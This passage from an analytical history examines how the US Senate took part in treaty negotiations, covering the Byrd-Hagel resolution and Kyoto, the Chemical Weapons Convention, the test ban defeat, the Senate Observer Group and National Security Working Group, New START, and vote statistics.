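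Robert Byrd, who had helped found the Observer Group and came from a coal-mining state, thought the Berlin decision was a blunder. He and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, wrote the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), which said the United States should not sign any agreement that set new limits for industrialized countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. The preamble recommended that a bipartisan group of senators monitor the talks, a degree of oversight that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called "unusual" in its report, *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). The Senate adopted the resolution 95 to 0 on July 25, 1997, with five senators absent, according to its *Roll Call Vote 105th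 Congress* (1997).

Vandenberg had drafted his 1948 resolution with the State Department to advance an alliance they both wanted. Hagel, by contrast, told the Senate that his resolution was "intended to change the course of negotiations", according to the Congressional Record (1997). Its first condition contradicted what the parties had agreed in Berlin more than two years earlier, so American negotiators could meet it only if the developing countries gave up an exemption they had already won.

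The vote was unanimous, but the text was vague enough that senators who agreed on little else could support it. Pat Roberts of Kansas said the resolution put the Senate on record against any legally binding UN treaty on greenhouse gases. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who wanted a treaty, called the cosponsors a "strange hybrid" and argued that poorer countries could take several years longer to reach a goal if they were making an honest effort. Byrd said their first commitments could be "relatively modest". Kerry wanted countries to be able to trade emission allowances, while Hagel opposed any such trading. The condition on economic harm was even vaguer, because the administration had just abandoned its attempt to estimate what a treaty would cost.

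### Senators at Kyoto

Senate leaders set up the monitoring group and made Hagel its chairman. The administration was also willing to have House observers. Benjamin Gilman, chairman of the House International Relations Committee, said at a hearing that he planned to accept the administration's offer of a congressional observer group.

Around the start of October, Under Secretary of State Timothy Wirth, the chief negotiator, told the Senate group in a briefing that the Kyoto agreement was very unlikely to include developing countries. Within days, Hagel repeated this on the Senate floor and predicted that the Senate would defeat such a treaty (*Global Warming*, Congressional Record, 1997). The administration had given an opponent two months' notice of its weakest point, though Hagel could have guessed it from the Berlin decision, which was public.

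President Clinton then tried to narrow the gap. On October 22 he pledged that the United States would accept no binding obligations unless key developing countries "meaningfully participate", a phrase the Illinois General Assembly later quoted in its own resolution. He was asking for less than the Senate had, since a country can participate meaningfully without accepting a scheduled limit. Some senators said his plan complied fully with the Senate's resolution. The Congressional Record shows that an opponent answered the next day by reading the Senate's exact words aloud.

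Three Republican senators (Hagel, John Chafee and Mike Enzi) and three Democrats (Kerry, Joseph Lieberman and Max Baucus) joined the US delegation in Kyoto. They could question the American negotiators and hear other governments' positions directly rather than through the administration. *02 Dec 1997 Kyoto Daily Bulletin #2* (1997), published by the National Center for Public Policy Research, which opposed the treaty, reported that Hagel met privately with Chinese delegates, who politely told him that China would accept no further commitments.

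On December 11 the industrialized countries agreed to binding limits on six greenhouse gases, while developing countries accepted no limits. The United States accepted a target of 7 percent below its 1990 emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. The administration calculated that technical allowances reduced this to about 3 percent. Byrd pointed out that both figures understated the effort, because emissions were rising and the country would have to cut them to more than 30 percent below their projected level. American negotiators won an exemption for some military operations abroad and the right to trade emission allowances.

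In a speech the next month, printed in the Congressional Record (1998), Byrd praised the negotiators but said the protocol met neither of the Senate's conditions. His complaint on the second was that nobody could yet tell what the limits would cost. He saw "virtually no chance" of a two-thirds vote and reported that Clinton agreed. He had already asked the president in December to put off signing, and he now warned that developing countries might take a signature to mean that American demands on them were not serious.

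The administration signed the protocol in November 1998, during the next round of talks, in Buenos Aires, but never submitted it to the Senate. Hagel returned from the talks, called the agreement "not ratifiable" and proposed scrapping it, according to edie's *Senator calls for Kyoto Treaty to be scrapped*. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. In a letter to Hagel and three other senators, he gave the same two reasons as the resolution and cited the 95–0 vote.

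### Was the resolution advice or a veto?

The resolution was legally only advice, like Vandenberg's, and the Clinton administration later signed the kind of agreement the Senate had warned against. But 95 senators, far more than are needed to block a treaty, had said they would not accept one that left out developing countries, so the resolution in effect vetoed such a treaty in advance.

The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* gives the resolution too much credit when it states that the United States never ratified the protocol because it violated the resolution. Manufacturers, farm organizations and the main American labor federation all opposed the treaty before the vote, and it is hard to see how it would have won 67 votes in the Senate. The resolution probably mattered more for its effect on the treaty's supporters,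 such as Kerry. They had gone on record with a demand before seeing the text, which made it awkward to settle for less later.

The Byrd-Hagel resolution was less successful as advice. Byrd thought it would give the Senate "a seat at the negotiating table" and strengthen the American team. A negotiator can use a threat from his legislature if the other side badly wants the agreement and can still offer something to save it. This had worked in the North Atlantic Treaty negotiations because the Europeans needed an American promise. In 1997 the developing countries already had their exemption, and the other industrialized countries could not give it up on their behalf. The Senate might have had more influence in early 1995, before the Berlin meeting, when the American position on developing countries was still open.

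### The Chemical Weapons Convention: bargaining after signature

The Senate could still approve a disputed treaty if the administration was prepared to bargain. On April 24, 1997, three months before the Byrd–Hagel vote, it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. The convention bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants, sometimes at short notice. The first Bush administration had signed it in January 1993, a week before leaving office. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the treaty required the United States to give up little it planned to keep.

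According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Observer Group had followed these negotiations too. But about 40 of the 100 senators in office in 1997 had arrived after the talks ended in 1992, so they had missed anything the observers passed on to colleagues during the talks. This weakness of early involvement had not shown in the START vote, when the original observers were still in office.

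The Senate had planned to vote on the convention in September 1996. Bob Dole, who had left the Senate to run for president against Clinton, came out against it, and the administration asked for a postponement because it lacked the votes. After Clinton won reelection, he needed Helms to let the treaty out of committee and Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Republican majority leader, to schedule a vote. Helms wanted to abolish three foreign policy agencies and move their work into the State Department. In April 1997 Clinton announced a plan that gave him most of this, merging the arms control and information agencies into the department. Officials denied trading the merger for the vote, but few people believed them because of the timing. Helms allowed the vote but still opposed the treaty.

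The administration also negotiated over the resolution of ratification, with Joseph Biden leading for the Senate Democrats. The two sides agreed on 28 conditions. One barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Helms wanted five others that the administration would not accept, and these went to the Senate floor. One would have kept the United States out until Russia joined, and another until several hostile governments did. The Senate removed each by majority vote. On the morning of the final vote, Clinton wrote to Lott promising to withdraw the United States from the convention if other members used its provisions on trade and technical help to spread chemical weapons. Lott then announced his support.

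All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favor, seven votes more than the treaty needed. It also helped Clinton that Dole had changed his mind and endorsed the treaty the day before, that the chemical industry wanted it, and that it was due to take effect on April 29 with or without the United States. But Lott had made his doubts clear, and without the concessions the Senate might not have voted before that date. The drawbacks of those concessions became clearer in October 1998, when Congress passed the law to carry out the convention. The law let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which gave other governments an excuse to claim the same right.

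### The test ban defeat

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, got none of this preparation. Congress had signaled early support in 1992, when, under Democratic control, it passed a law to end American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. But that law needed only simple majorities, and many of the members who passed it had left before the treaty came to a vote.

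Clinton signed the test ban treaty in September 1996 and submitted it to the Senate a year later. Helms declined to hold hearings on it because he wanted the Senate to deal first with changes to the ABM Treaty and with the Kyoto Protocol, which he expected to defeat. In the summer of 1999 all 45 Democrats signed a letter demanding hearings, and one of them, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, threatened to hold up other Senate business. Jon Kyl of Arizona and a few Republican colleagues had been quietly counting votes, and by September they had more than enough to defeat the treaty.

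Lott then offered the Democrats a vote within two weeks. The schedule needed unanimous consent, so they could have refused, but they had been demanding action for months and accepted. The committees held only a few hearings in the week before the debate, far fewer than they had held on the INF Treaty. When the administration finally counted votes, it was far short of the number it needed. Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but changing the schedule also needed unanimous consent, and a few conservatives objected.

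On October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 48 votes to 51, with only four Republicans in favor. Byrd, who thought the Senate had not done its work properly, answered "present". That left 99 votes, and the treaty fell 18 short of the required two-thirds.

More preparation would almost certainly have spared Clinton the defeat, if only because he would have learned in time not to agree to the vote, but it is much less likely that he would have won. Richard Lugar, a founding co-chairman of the Observer Group and one of the Senate's best-informed arms control supporters, complained about the rushed debate but opposed the treaty on its merits. He doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests or keep its own weapons reliable indefinitely without testing. Ted Stevens, John Warner and Don Nickles, the other original Republican observers still in the Senate, also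 voted no. These men had followed arms talks for almost fifteen years, so ignorance is a poor explanation of their votes.

Consulting Congress before signature might have helped keep one term in the test ban treaty, a special right to withdraw after ten years. The administration had at first wanted this right, which would have eased the worry about aging weapons, but dropped it in 1995 because countries without nuclear weapons objected. Republican senators following the talks closely would probably have fought to keep it, though it is unclear whether other governments would then have signed.

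### The Observer Group gets a new name

The Observer Group had changed before the test ban vote. In March 1999 Lott submitted a resolution to reconstitute it as the National Security Working Group, and the Senate took it up the same day by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Record. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, supported the change. The group could now also follow talks on missile defense and export controls and meet legislators from other countries, including Russia and Israel.

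The Federation of American Scientists sees the new remit as Lott's attempt to reduce the Senate's attention to arms control. The group was renamed almost seven months before the test ban was defeated, though the Federation's account suggests that the defeat came first. Lott may well have wanted to move the group away from treaties he disliked, but he also had ordinary reasons for the new subjects. The Senate had just voted overwhelmingly to build a national missile defense, and Congress was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Still, the change gave the group a less definite job than following arms talks, since export controls are mostly a matter of domestic law and seldom lead to a treaty vote.

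The Senate extended the group's life several times. A resolution introduced in the 2003–2004 Congress, summarized by LegiList, would have let the group study any national security question that the two party leaders jointly chose. By then it had few negotiations to observe. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 without asking Congress, which ended the long argument with Russia over amending it. He signed one nuclear arms treaty, a short agreement with Russia in May 2002. It required each country to reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, but it had no inspection rules of its own and let each side cut its forces much as it already planned. The Senate approved it 95 to 0 in March 2003. Observers were not needed to build support for such an easy treaty, and the group remained mostly inactive until new talks with Russia began in 2009.

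### A second climate observer group

The idea of observers lasted longer in climate policy. Lugar and Biden, the senior members of the Committee on Foreign Relations, wanted the United States to return to serious climate negotiations, with senators involved from the beginning. Their first attempt, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 312*, proposed a bipartisan observer group chosen by the committee's chairman and its senior minority member. They introduced a similar resolution in January 2007, after Democrats had won the Senate and Biden had become chairman.

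The 2005 text kept Byrd–Hagel's demand that China and India take part: under it, the United States was to seek commitments from "all countries that are major emitters". But it also accepted that countries had "common but differentiated responsibilities", so their commitments could vary, and it dropped the requirement of the same compliance period. Its observers were to monitor the talks and report back, as Hagel's group was, and also to make sure that the Senate could consider a treaty promptly. A related proposal in the Congressional Record from 2007 would have added to the observers the leaders of the environment committee, who would have had to write much of the law to carry out any agreement.

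The Committee on Foreign Relations approved the resolution on March 28, 2007. The Biden Campaign's *Biden-Lugar Resolution Calling For American Leadership on Climate Change* (2007) called it the first climate measure to leave any committee in that Congress. The resolution went onto the Senate calendar on March 29. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.RES.312 in Other Congresses* lists no later action, and the full Senate never voted on it.

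## The National Security Working Group and New START, 2009 to 2026

The START treaty of 1991, which gave American and Russian inspectors the right to visit each other's missile bases, was due to expire on December 5, 2009. Barack Obama wanted a replacement, which became known as New START. The National Security Working Group now had a negotiation to follow, after most of a decade with little to observe.

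Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who had quietly counted votes against the test ban in 1999, now co-chaired the group. On April 1, 2009, he wrote to Rose Gottemoeller, who was about to lead the talks for the State Department, and asked her to start briefing the group as soon as the Senate confirmed her. The department promised the next day that she would give "regular and complete briefings" to the group and to three Senate committees. By June 8 Kyl was dissatisfied. In a speech printed with both letters in the Congressional Record's *START* (2009), he warned that the administration was heading for an easily avoidable confrontation with the Senate.

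He also set out his terms. He wanted the Pentagon to finish its review of how many nuclear weapons the country needed before negotiators agreed to a lower number, and he wanted a plan to modernize the warheads and the nuclear weapons complex, meaning the laboratories and factories that maintain them. In the meantime he would have extended the old treaty for a year or two. The administration therefore knew about the modernization demand ten months before it signed the treaty, and modernization remained one of his main demands until the final vote.

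Four weeks after that speech, on July 6, Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed a joint understanding. The treaty would limit each country to between 1,500 and 1,675 deployed long-range warheads, and to between 500 and 1,100 missiles and bombers to deliver them. The Federation of American Scientists dates the group's revival from the same day, so the presidents had already chosen the ranges for the treaty's main limits when regular briefings began. The final limits, 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, fell within those ranges. Senators could still hope to influence the inspections, the counting rules and anything the treaty said about missile defense.

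Before a briefing on October 8, Kyl's staff circulated a memo complaining that the draft treaty had come without rules for checking compliance. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, obtained a copy and attacked it in Arms Control Wonk's *Dead Hand, START and Strategy Stability* (2009). He doubted that the administration meant to leave those rules out, though he agreed with Kyl that they were important. Republicans now wanted to extend the old treaty, but Lewis recalled that the Bush administration had passed up the chance. He thought the Russians would go home if Gottemoeller proposed an extension now.

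### Two senators in Geneva

In November, Kyl and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, went to Geneva to observe the talks. They were the only senators to go, whereas ten had gone to the opening of the 1985 talks. They filed a joint classified memorandum for the group's members and one designated aide per member. Kyl also gave the Senate his own account on November 21, printed in the Congressional Record as *NSWG Travel* (2009).

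Kyl thanked Gottemoeller and said he still hoped to support the treaty. But START would expire in two weeks, and he had gathered from both delegations that there had been "virtually no talk" of how to keep inspections going until the new treaty took effect. The Senate had taken 287 days to approve the three-page Moscow Treaty of 2002 and 429 days to approve START, so the gap could be long. Kyl said the failure to address it bordered on malpractice. He also feared that the Russians were holding out for better terms because Obama would want to have a treaty when he collected the Nobel Peace Prize in December.

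Kimball (2009), in *Don't Stop with START*, called Kyl's claim about the gap erroneous. Ploughshares' *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Moves to Extend START Verification Measures* (2009) reported that the committee had just acted on a measure to let inspections continue for six months. Kyl himself had co-sponsored the measure with Richard Lugar and the committee's Democratic chairman, John Kerry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Borderline Malpractice*.

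Kyl was right on the practical question. Inspections stopped in December 2009, and a year later there were still no American inspectors in Russia. He had done an observer's job by going to Geneva and finding a real weakness, but he went so late that negotiators had only two weeks to fix it.

The Federation also cites a November 23 report on the trip that Kyl addressed only to the group's Republican members. The 1985 observers had issued joint public statements, but in 2009 the two parties shared a classified memorandum and Kyl alone gave the public account.

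### Why the organizers opened the meetings

Accounts of Kyl's part in the group differ sharply. Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, defended the group in a March 2013 speech on committee budgets, when another senator was trying to cut off its money. He said it let senators meet the administration "early in the process of negotiation", ask many questions and give advice, which he believed headed off problems when the treaty reached the Senate. Levin had chaired some of the group's meetings, so he was partly praising his own work.

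Nickolas Roth's history for the Federation quotes an unnamed congressional staff member who saw the same meetings very differently. According to the staff member, Kyl asked hard questions so that his colleagues would see him attack the treaty, and for him the group "was just a tool to stop the policy". Roth adds that Kyl used missile defense and modernization to slow the Senate down, partly to keep the administration from turning next to the test ban.

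Senate staff responded by opening the meetings to every member of the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees. They also made sure that either Kerry or Levin chaired them and was prepared to answer questions. About half of those invited came. The two committees had around forty members between them, so about twenty senators probably attended, compared with twelve in the original Observer Group.

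The change gave Kyl a larger audience, but the organizers seem to have decided that he would do less harm in front of colleagues who also heard the answers than in a small group where he was the senior Republican. It also had the advantage of including many senators who would later question officials about the treaty in their own committees. But the group lost some of the intimacy of 1985, when a dozen senators could get to know the negotiators and speak fairly freely.

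Both accounts of Kyl are probably partly true. He had asked for briefings before anyone else, said what he wanted and tried to keep the inspections going. Someone who only wanted to wreck the talks would not have done these things. But he could have done them all and still intended to vote no, and the group had no way of finding out whether he did.

Some senators also worked outside the group. In February 2010, Kyl, John McCain and Joseph Lieberman wrote to the national security adviser, James Jones, worried that Obama might accept limits on American missile defense to get a treaty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). The letter apparently followed reports that Russia would claim a right to withdraw if American defenses grew too strong. Russia issued such a statement in April, the day before the signing. The senators had spotted the problem two months earlier, but American negotiators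 had little ability to prevent Russia from stating its own position.

### From signature to the committee vote

Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on April 8, 2010. Ten months of closed meetings had perhaps informed senators, but had produced few public advocates. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Start Status Report* (2010), written by supporters of the treaty, recalled supporters' complaints that senators and officials had hardly spoken up for it during the talks. The administration campaigned much more visibly once the text was complete. The secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff appeared together to promote the treaty, and Gottemoeller's team briefed senators and their aides.

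*Congress Needs Bigger Role in Arms Control* (Rojansky and Semmel, June 2010) described the Working Group as less active than its predecessor, the Observer Group, and asked the Senate to revive the earlier group. Rojansky and Semmel wanted the revived group's members to study the signed treaty, meet Russian officials and, if necessary, visit sites in Russia, though they conceded that an earlier start would have been better.

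Most of the questioning took place in committee instead. The Foreign Relations Committee held 12 hearings and other committees held nine, according to Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). The Senate had held eight hearings on START II and four on the Moscow Treaty. Brookings counted more than 20 hearings and briefings over the summer and almost 1,000 written questions. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, boycotted the hearings for a time because the committee had called no witness who opposed the treaty.

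The hearings allowed senators to get an official answer in public and then make it part of the terms on which they consented, as they did with missiles launched from railway cars. Republicans noticed that the treaty did not expressly mention these missiles, which the Soviet Union had once deployed. *Stopping New START* (Penketh, 2010) reports that a Pentagon official told the committee that neither country had such missiles, and that any new ones would count toward the limits. The Senate later wrote this into the resolution of ratification, as an understanding that a rail-launched missile with a range above 5,500 kilometers is an intercontinental missile under the treaty.

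### The negotiating record again

On May 6, a week before Obama submitted the treaty, six Republican senators asked him for the negotiating record. They and others suspected that the administration had secretly promised to limit missile defenses, or at least that Russia understood the treaty differently than the United States did. The administration refused to hand over the full record but gave senators a summary of what the two sides had said about missile defense.

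Reif (2010), in *Sharing New START's Negotiating Record Is Unwarranted*, defended the refusal to give senators the record. Senators who won access to the ABM Treaty's record in 1987 were still receiving documents 17 months later, so the request for New START's record looked to him like a way to delay the vote. He also argued that nobody was reinterpreting New START, as the Reagan administration had done with the ABM Treaty, and that the Senate's 1988 condition already held the president to his officials' testimony about a treaty's meaning. He added that American notes could not show what the Russians had understood.

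His last point is the weakest. Notes of what Russian negotiators said about missile defense would be some evidence of what they understood. The 1988 condition does not support his point, because it governs only how the United States reads a treaty. He is more convincing about the loss of candor, which the Committee on Foreign Relations had also feared in 1988.

Observers can assure colleagues that there is no secret deal only if they believe it themselves, and the request also suggests that the Working Group had not convinced all its members. Members had received briefings throughout the talks, and Kyl had met both delegations in Geneva, yet he was among those who said they needed the record to settle their doubts.

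Kerry postponed the committee's vote by six weeks so that senators could read more. On September 16 the committee approved the treaty with three Republicans in favor: Lugar, Bob Corker of Tennessee and Johnny Isakson of Georgia.

### Bargaining over the nuclear weapons complex

By August, Brookings judged, the hearings had answered most questions about the treaty itself, and the debate shifted to funding. Congress had prepared for this during the negotiations by calling for a ten-year plan for the nuclear arsenal in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010. The administration had pledged $80 billion for the weapons complex over the decade. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates wanted the money as much as Kyl did, and told senators he saw the treaty as "a vehicle to finally be able to get what we need" for modernization.

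The Arms Control Association's *Obama Pushes for Vote on New START* (2010) cites a White House count of at least 30 meetings or conversations with Kyl or his staff about the treaty since August 2009. Some were extremely detailed. An internal email from November 2010, which the U.S. Department of State (2016) later released, covers tritium production, the timing of a decision on a new warhead and a $30 million shortfall for neutron generators. It also records Kyl's complaint that this was a lot to digest quickly and that any deal would need a schedule.

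That month the White House offered another $5 billion for the complex. Kyl answered on November 16 that there was too little time to finish the treaty that year. The White House had thought it was close to a deal. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that the White House feared it would be unable to win approval in the new Senate. Democrats had lost seats in the midterm elections, so from January the treaty would need at least 14 Republican votes instead of nine. On November 17, Lugar told reporters that the Senate should vote without a deal.

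Obama and the Democratic leaders took that advice and brought the treaty to the floor in December. Kyl and Kerry argued about whether the administration would commit to a new nuclear-capable bomber. Kerry said that the existing missiles and submarines would last until at least 2027, well past the treaty's ten years, and that later presidents and Congresses would decide what replaced them. Kyl replied that new weapons take so long to build that the decisions were due soon. Without nuclear bombers, he said, a limit of 700 missiles and bombers might be too low. The question was serious, but it concerned American defense plans, and no Russian concession could have settled it.

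### The vote, and what won it

On December 22, 2010, the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26. With three senators absent, the treaty needed 65. Thirteen Republicans voted in favor, including four members of the Working Group. Kyl and McCain voted no, while Lieberman, who had signed their February letter, voted yes. Three of the thirteen Republicans were about to leave the Senate. The supporters still in the Senate a month later would not have been enough to approve the treaty on their own, so the decision to go ahead without Kyl seems as important as anything that happened in the briefings.

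The Congressional Record (2010) prints the final resolution of ratification, which has 14 conditions, three understandings and 12 declarations. Senators obtained all of these after the signing, without reopening the treaty's text. If Congress failed to fund the ten-year plan, the president had to report within 60 days how he would make up the shortfall and whether the treaty was still in the national interest. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, he also had to seek talks with Russia on tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons that New START did not cover. Another condition, which Corker had proposed in a slightly different form, required him to tell Russia that better American missile defenses would not justify withdrawal.

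Susan Collins of Maine explained her vote at unusual length in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904, as Modified* (2010). She had attended seven Armed Services Committee hearings and several classified briefings, some of which may have been the Working Group's. She had also met privately with Gottemoeller and consulted Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had advised four Republican presidents. She welcomed the new commitments of money for modernization, which she put at $4.1 billion. Her one remaining objection in early December was that the treaty ignored Russia's much larger stock of tactical weapons, and she asked the administration for its plan in writing. Gates and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton promised in reply to seek reductions.

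Collins supported the treaty mainly because she thought the alternative was no inspections in Russia. Kyl, who opposed the treaty, had complained about the gap in inspections in November 2009, and that gap had since become one of the best arguments for ratifying it.

Military support for the treaty was harder to dismiss than the administration's own arguments. Gates had served George W. Bush, and the uniformed commanders unanimously backed the treaty. Their testimony mattered most on missile defense, because the general who ran the program said the treaty would not constrain it. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who had helped Kyl defeat the test ban, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the United States was obliged to ratify. Republicans could find few experts of similar standing who opposed the treaty.

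Money for the weapons complex probably helped win votes too, though not Kyl's. The resolution required the president to certify that he would speed up the design of two large buildings for the complex and seek full funding for them. One of these, a uranium plant, was planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and both of Tennessee's Republican senators voted for the treaty. But one of them, Corker, also belonged to the Working Group, sat through the committee's hearings and won a condition on missile defense. Any of these could have decided his vote, and he may well have voted yes without them.

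More information did not always produce support. Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, described repeated hearings, phone calls, trips to France and Britain, and a long talk with Sam Nunn, a founder of the Observer Group. He said Kerry and Lugar had tried to answer all his questions. He still had five concerns in mid-December, including whether future Congresses would pay for modernization, and he voted no. Mike Enzi of Wyoming also voted no and complained that senators outside the Foreign Relations Committee had not had all their questions answered.

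The group's effect on the votes is therefore hard to see, and the hearings, the generals and the money explain the Republican votes better. But the group followed the talks while they were under way, which nobody else in the Senate was doing. Kyl remarked in November 2009 that the Senate had not yet held a single hearing on them. Without the group, most of the senators who attended its meetings would have started learning about the treaty only in April 2010. The meetings probably improved their later questions, and they gave the administration early warning of the objections on modernization and missile defense. There is little sign that the group changed the text, built trust between the parties or persuaded opponents.

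### The group since New START

In March 2013 Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, proposed cutting the $700,000 that the Senate set aside for the Working Group, but the Senate rejected the proposal. Feinstein had become co-chairman that year with Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican. The Federation's history finds that the group was no better at bringing the parties together after 2010 and that Rubio, like Kyl, tried to impede Obama's arms control policy. It says this happened because Congress was more divided, Republicans were warier of binding agreements, and membership in the group brought little prestige.

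The Senate had not given the group a special role in following New START either. The resolution of ratification asked for briefings to the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees, at least four times a year on Russian compliance and at least twice a year on missile defense. Those committees have permanent staff and control legislation, whereas the group depends on the Senate to renew its authority and budget. Anyone who wanted to use the group again would first have to check the Senate's records to see who leads it now and whether it is still authorized.

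New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to in February 2021 without another Senate vote. Russia suspended its participation two years later, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor for the Senate to consider. In 2010 the Senate had declared that any further agreement to reduce or limit American arms in a militarily significant way must be a treaty, so in the Senate's view a successor would again need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting.

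## Did early involvement raise the odds of approval?

Presidents who gave members of Congress a part in the negotiations usually got their treaties approved, as these fourteen prominent cases since 1898 suggest.

| Treaty and Senate vote | Part Congress took before signing | President who signed | Party leading the Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace with Spain, 1899 | Senators negotiated | Republican | Republican | Approved 57–27 |
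| Versailles, 1919–20 | Almost none | Democrat | Republican | Rejected |
| Four-Power Treaty, 1922 | Senators as delegates | Republican | Republican | Approved narrowly |
| London naval treaty, 1930 | Senators as delegates | Republican | Republican | Approved easily |
| UN Charter, 1945 | Members of both houses as delegates | Democrat | Democratic | Approved 89–2 |
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | Advance resolution, help with wording | Democrat | Democratic | Approved 82–13 |
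| SALT II, signed 1979 | Members as advisers | Democrat | Democratic | No vote |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Observers | Republican | Democratic | Approved 93–5 |
| START, 1992 | Observers | Republican | Democratic | Approved 93–6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Observers | Republican | Republican | Approved 74–26 |
| Kyoto Protocol, signed 1998 | Advance resolution, observers | Democrat | Republican | Never submitted |
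| Test ban, 1999 | Little | Democrat | Republican | Rejected 48–51 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | Almost none | Republican | Republican | Approved 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Briefings, observers | Democrat | Democratic | Approved 71–26 |

Congress had a real part in eleven of these negotiations, and the Senate approved nine of the resulting treaties. It approved only one of the other three. But these treaties are famous partly because they were hard to pass or failed. The Senate also approves many tax and extradition treaties, often several in one vote, and few people remember how much senators knew about them beforehand. Adding just three approved routine treaties that presidents negotiated alone would raise the approval rate without real congressional involvement from one in three to four in six.

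On a less selective list, the approval rate is almost the same before and after the Senate created the Observer Group in 1985. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists fifteen major arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945. Congress eventually approved seven of the eight signed before the group existed, and the Senate approved six of the seven signed later. The group looks more useful if approval has to come within ten years of signing. The earlier figure then falls to five of eight, because the Senate did not approve two of the early treaties until 1990. With so few agreements, the answer depends on whether late approvals count.

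In the table, approval tracks the signing president's party more closely than it tracks early involvement. The Senate approved all seven treaties that Republicans signed and three of the seven that Democrats signed. Early involvement made no visible difference to the Republican treaties, since even the one with almost none, the Moscow Treaty, passed unanimously. Of the Democratic treaties, three of the five with early involvement passed, and both without it failed. The practice may have helped Democratic presidents, if it helped at all, but the evidence for this rests on only those two failures, the Treaty of Versailles and the test ban.

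Trade agreements can't add much to this comparison, because Congress has set objectives and required consultation for nearly all the major ones since 1974. Two Senate votes do suggest how much support an agreement can have before anyone sees the final text. Public Citizen's *Final Senate Vote on 1993 Fast Track* records that in June 1993 the Senate voted 76 to 16 to allow the fast procedure for the Uruguay Round of world trade talks. The Senate approved the resulting agreement in December 1994 by a vote usually given as 76 to 24, though the 76 supporters may not all have been the same senators.

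### How members of the groups voted

Comparing Observer Group members with other senators who voted on the same treaty avoids some of these problems. In his history of the group for the Federation of American Scientists, Nickolas Roth claims that every original member voted for both the INF Treaty and START, but the roll calls show that each treaty lacked the vote of at least one original member.

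Malcolm Wallop, a founding member, was one of the five senators who voted against the INF Treaty. The Los Angeles Times reported that Joseph Biden and John Glenn, neither of them founders, did not vote. The other eleven founders, counting Bob Dole and Robert Byrd, therefore all voted yes. On START, the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) lists Wallop as voting no again and Al Gore, who was running for vice president, as not voting. The other ten founders voted yes. The Senate had rejected Wallop's amendment to the START resolution the day before the START vote.

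Nearly all Democrats supported the arms treaties that came to a vote, whether or not they belonged to the group, so the only useful comparison is between Republican members and other Republicans. The figures for the first two treaties in the next table cover the founding members, including Dole. The later rosters come from the U.S. Senate (1999) and the Congressional Directory's *Congressional Advisory Boards, Commissions, and Groups* (2009).

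| Treaty | Republicans in the group who voted yes | Other Republicans who voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| START, 1992 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 33 of 37 (89%) |
| Test ban, 1999 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| New START, 2010 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |

New START was the only agreement with more support among the group's Republicans than among other Republicans. Ten Republicans were in the National Security Working Group in December 2009. Of these, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record, Thad Cochran, Richard Lugar, Bob Corker and George Voinovich voted yes, and Jon Kyl, Mitch McConnell, Lindsey Graham, Jeff Sessions, John McCain and James Risch voted no. In all, 13 of the 39 Republicans who voted supported the treaty, including nine of the 29 outside the group.

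Four of the ten Republicans in the group voted yes, a slightly higher rate than the nine of 29 among other Republicans. Roth's statement that "only four" of the thirteen Republican supporters belonged to the group makes this sound like a failure, but the group contained only about a quarter of the Republicans who voted. The difference between the two rates is too small to mean much. If one of the four had voted no, support in the group would have been 30 percent, just below the figure for other Republicans. Ten names drawn at random from the 39 Republicans would include four or more supporters about 44 percent of the time.

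These figures don't show that membership was useless either. Party leaders chose the members, and often chose senators who already had strong views on weapons. The 1999 roster included Jesse Helms, Kyl and James Inhofe, none of whom was a likely supporter of a test ban. Leaders announced that roster more than two years after President Clinton signed the treaty, so the test ban row reflects whom leaders appoint more than it reflects the effect of early involvement.

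The comparison would also miss any effect that members had on their colleagues. The founders wanted the group to inform the whole Senate, and if it did that perfectly, members and non-members would become equally likely to vote yes. In 2009, non-members could also attend the group's meetings if they sat on the Foreign Relations or Armed Services committees. Johnny Isakson and Susan Collins, both Republican supporters of New START, sat on those committees, but the comparison counts them as non-members.

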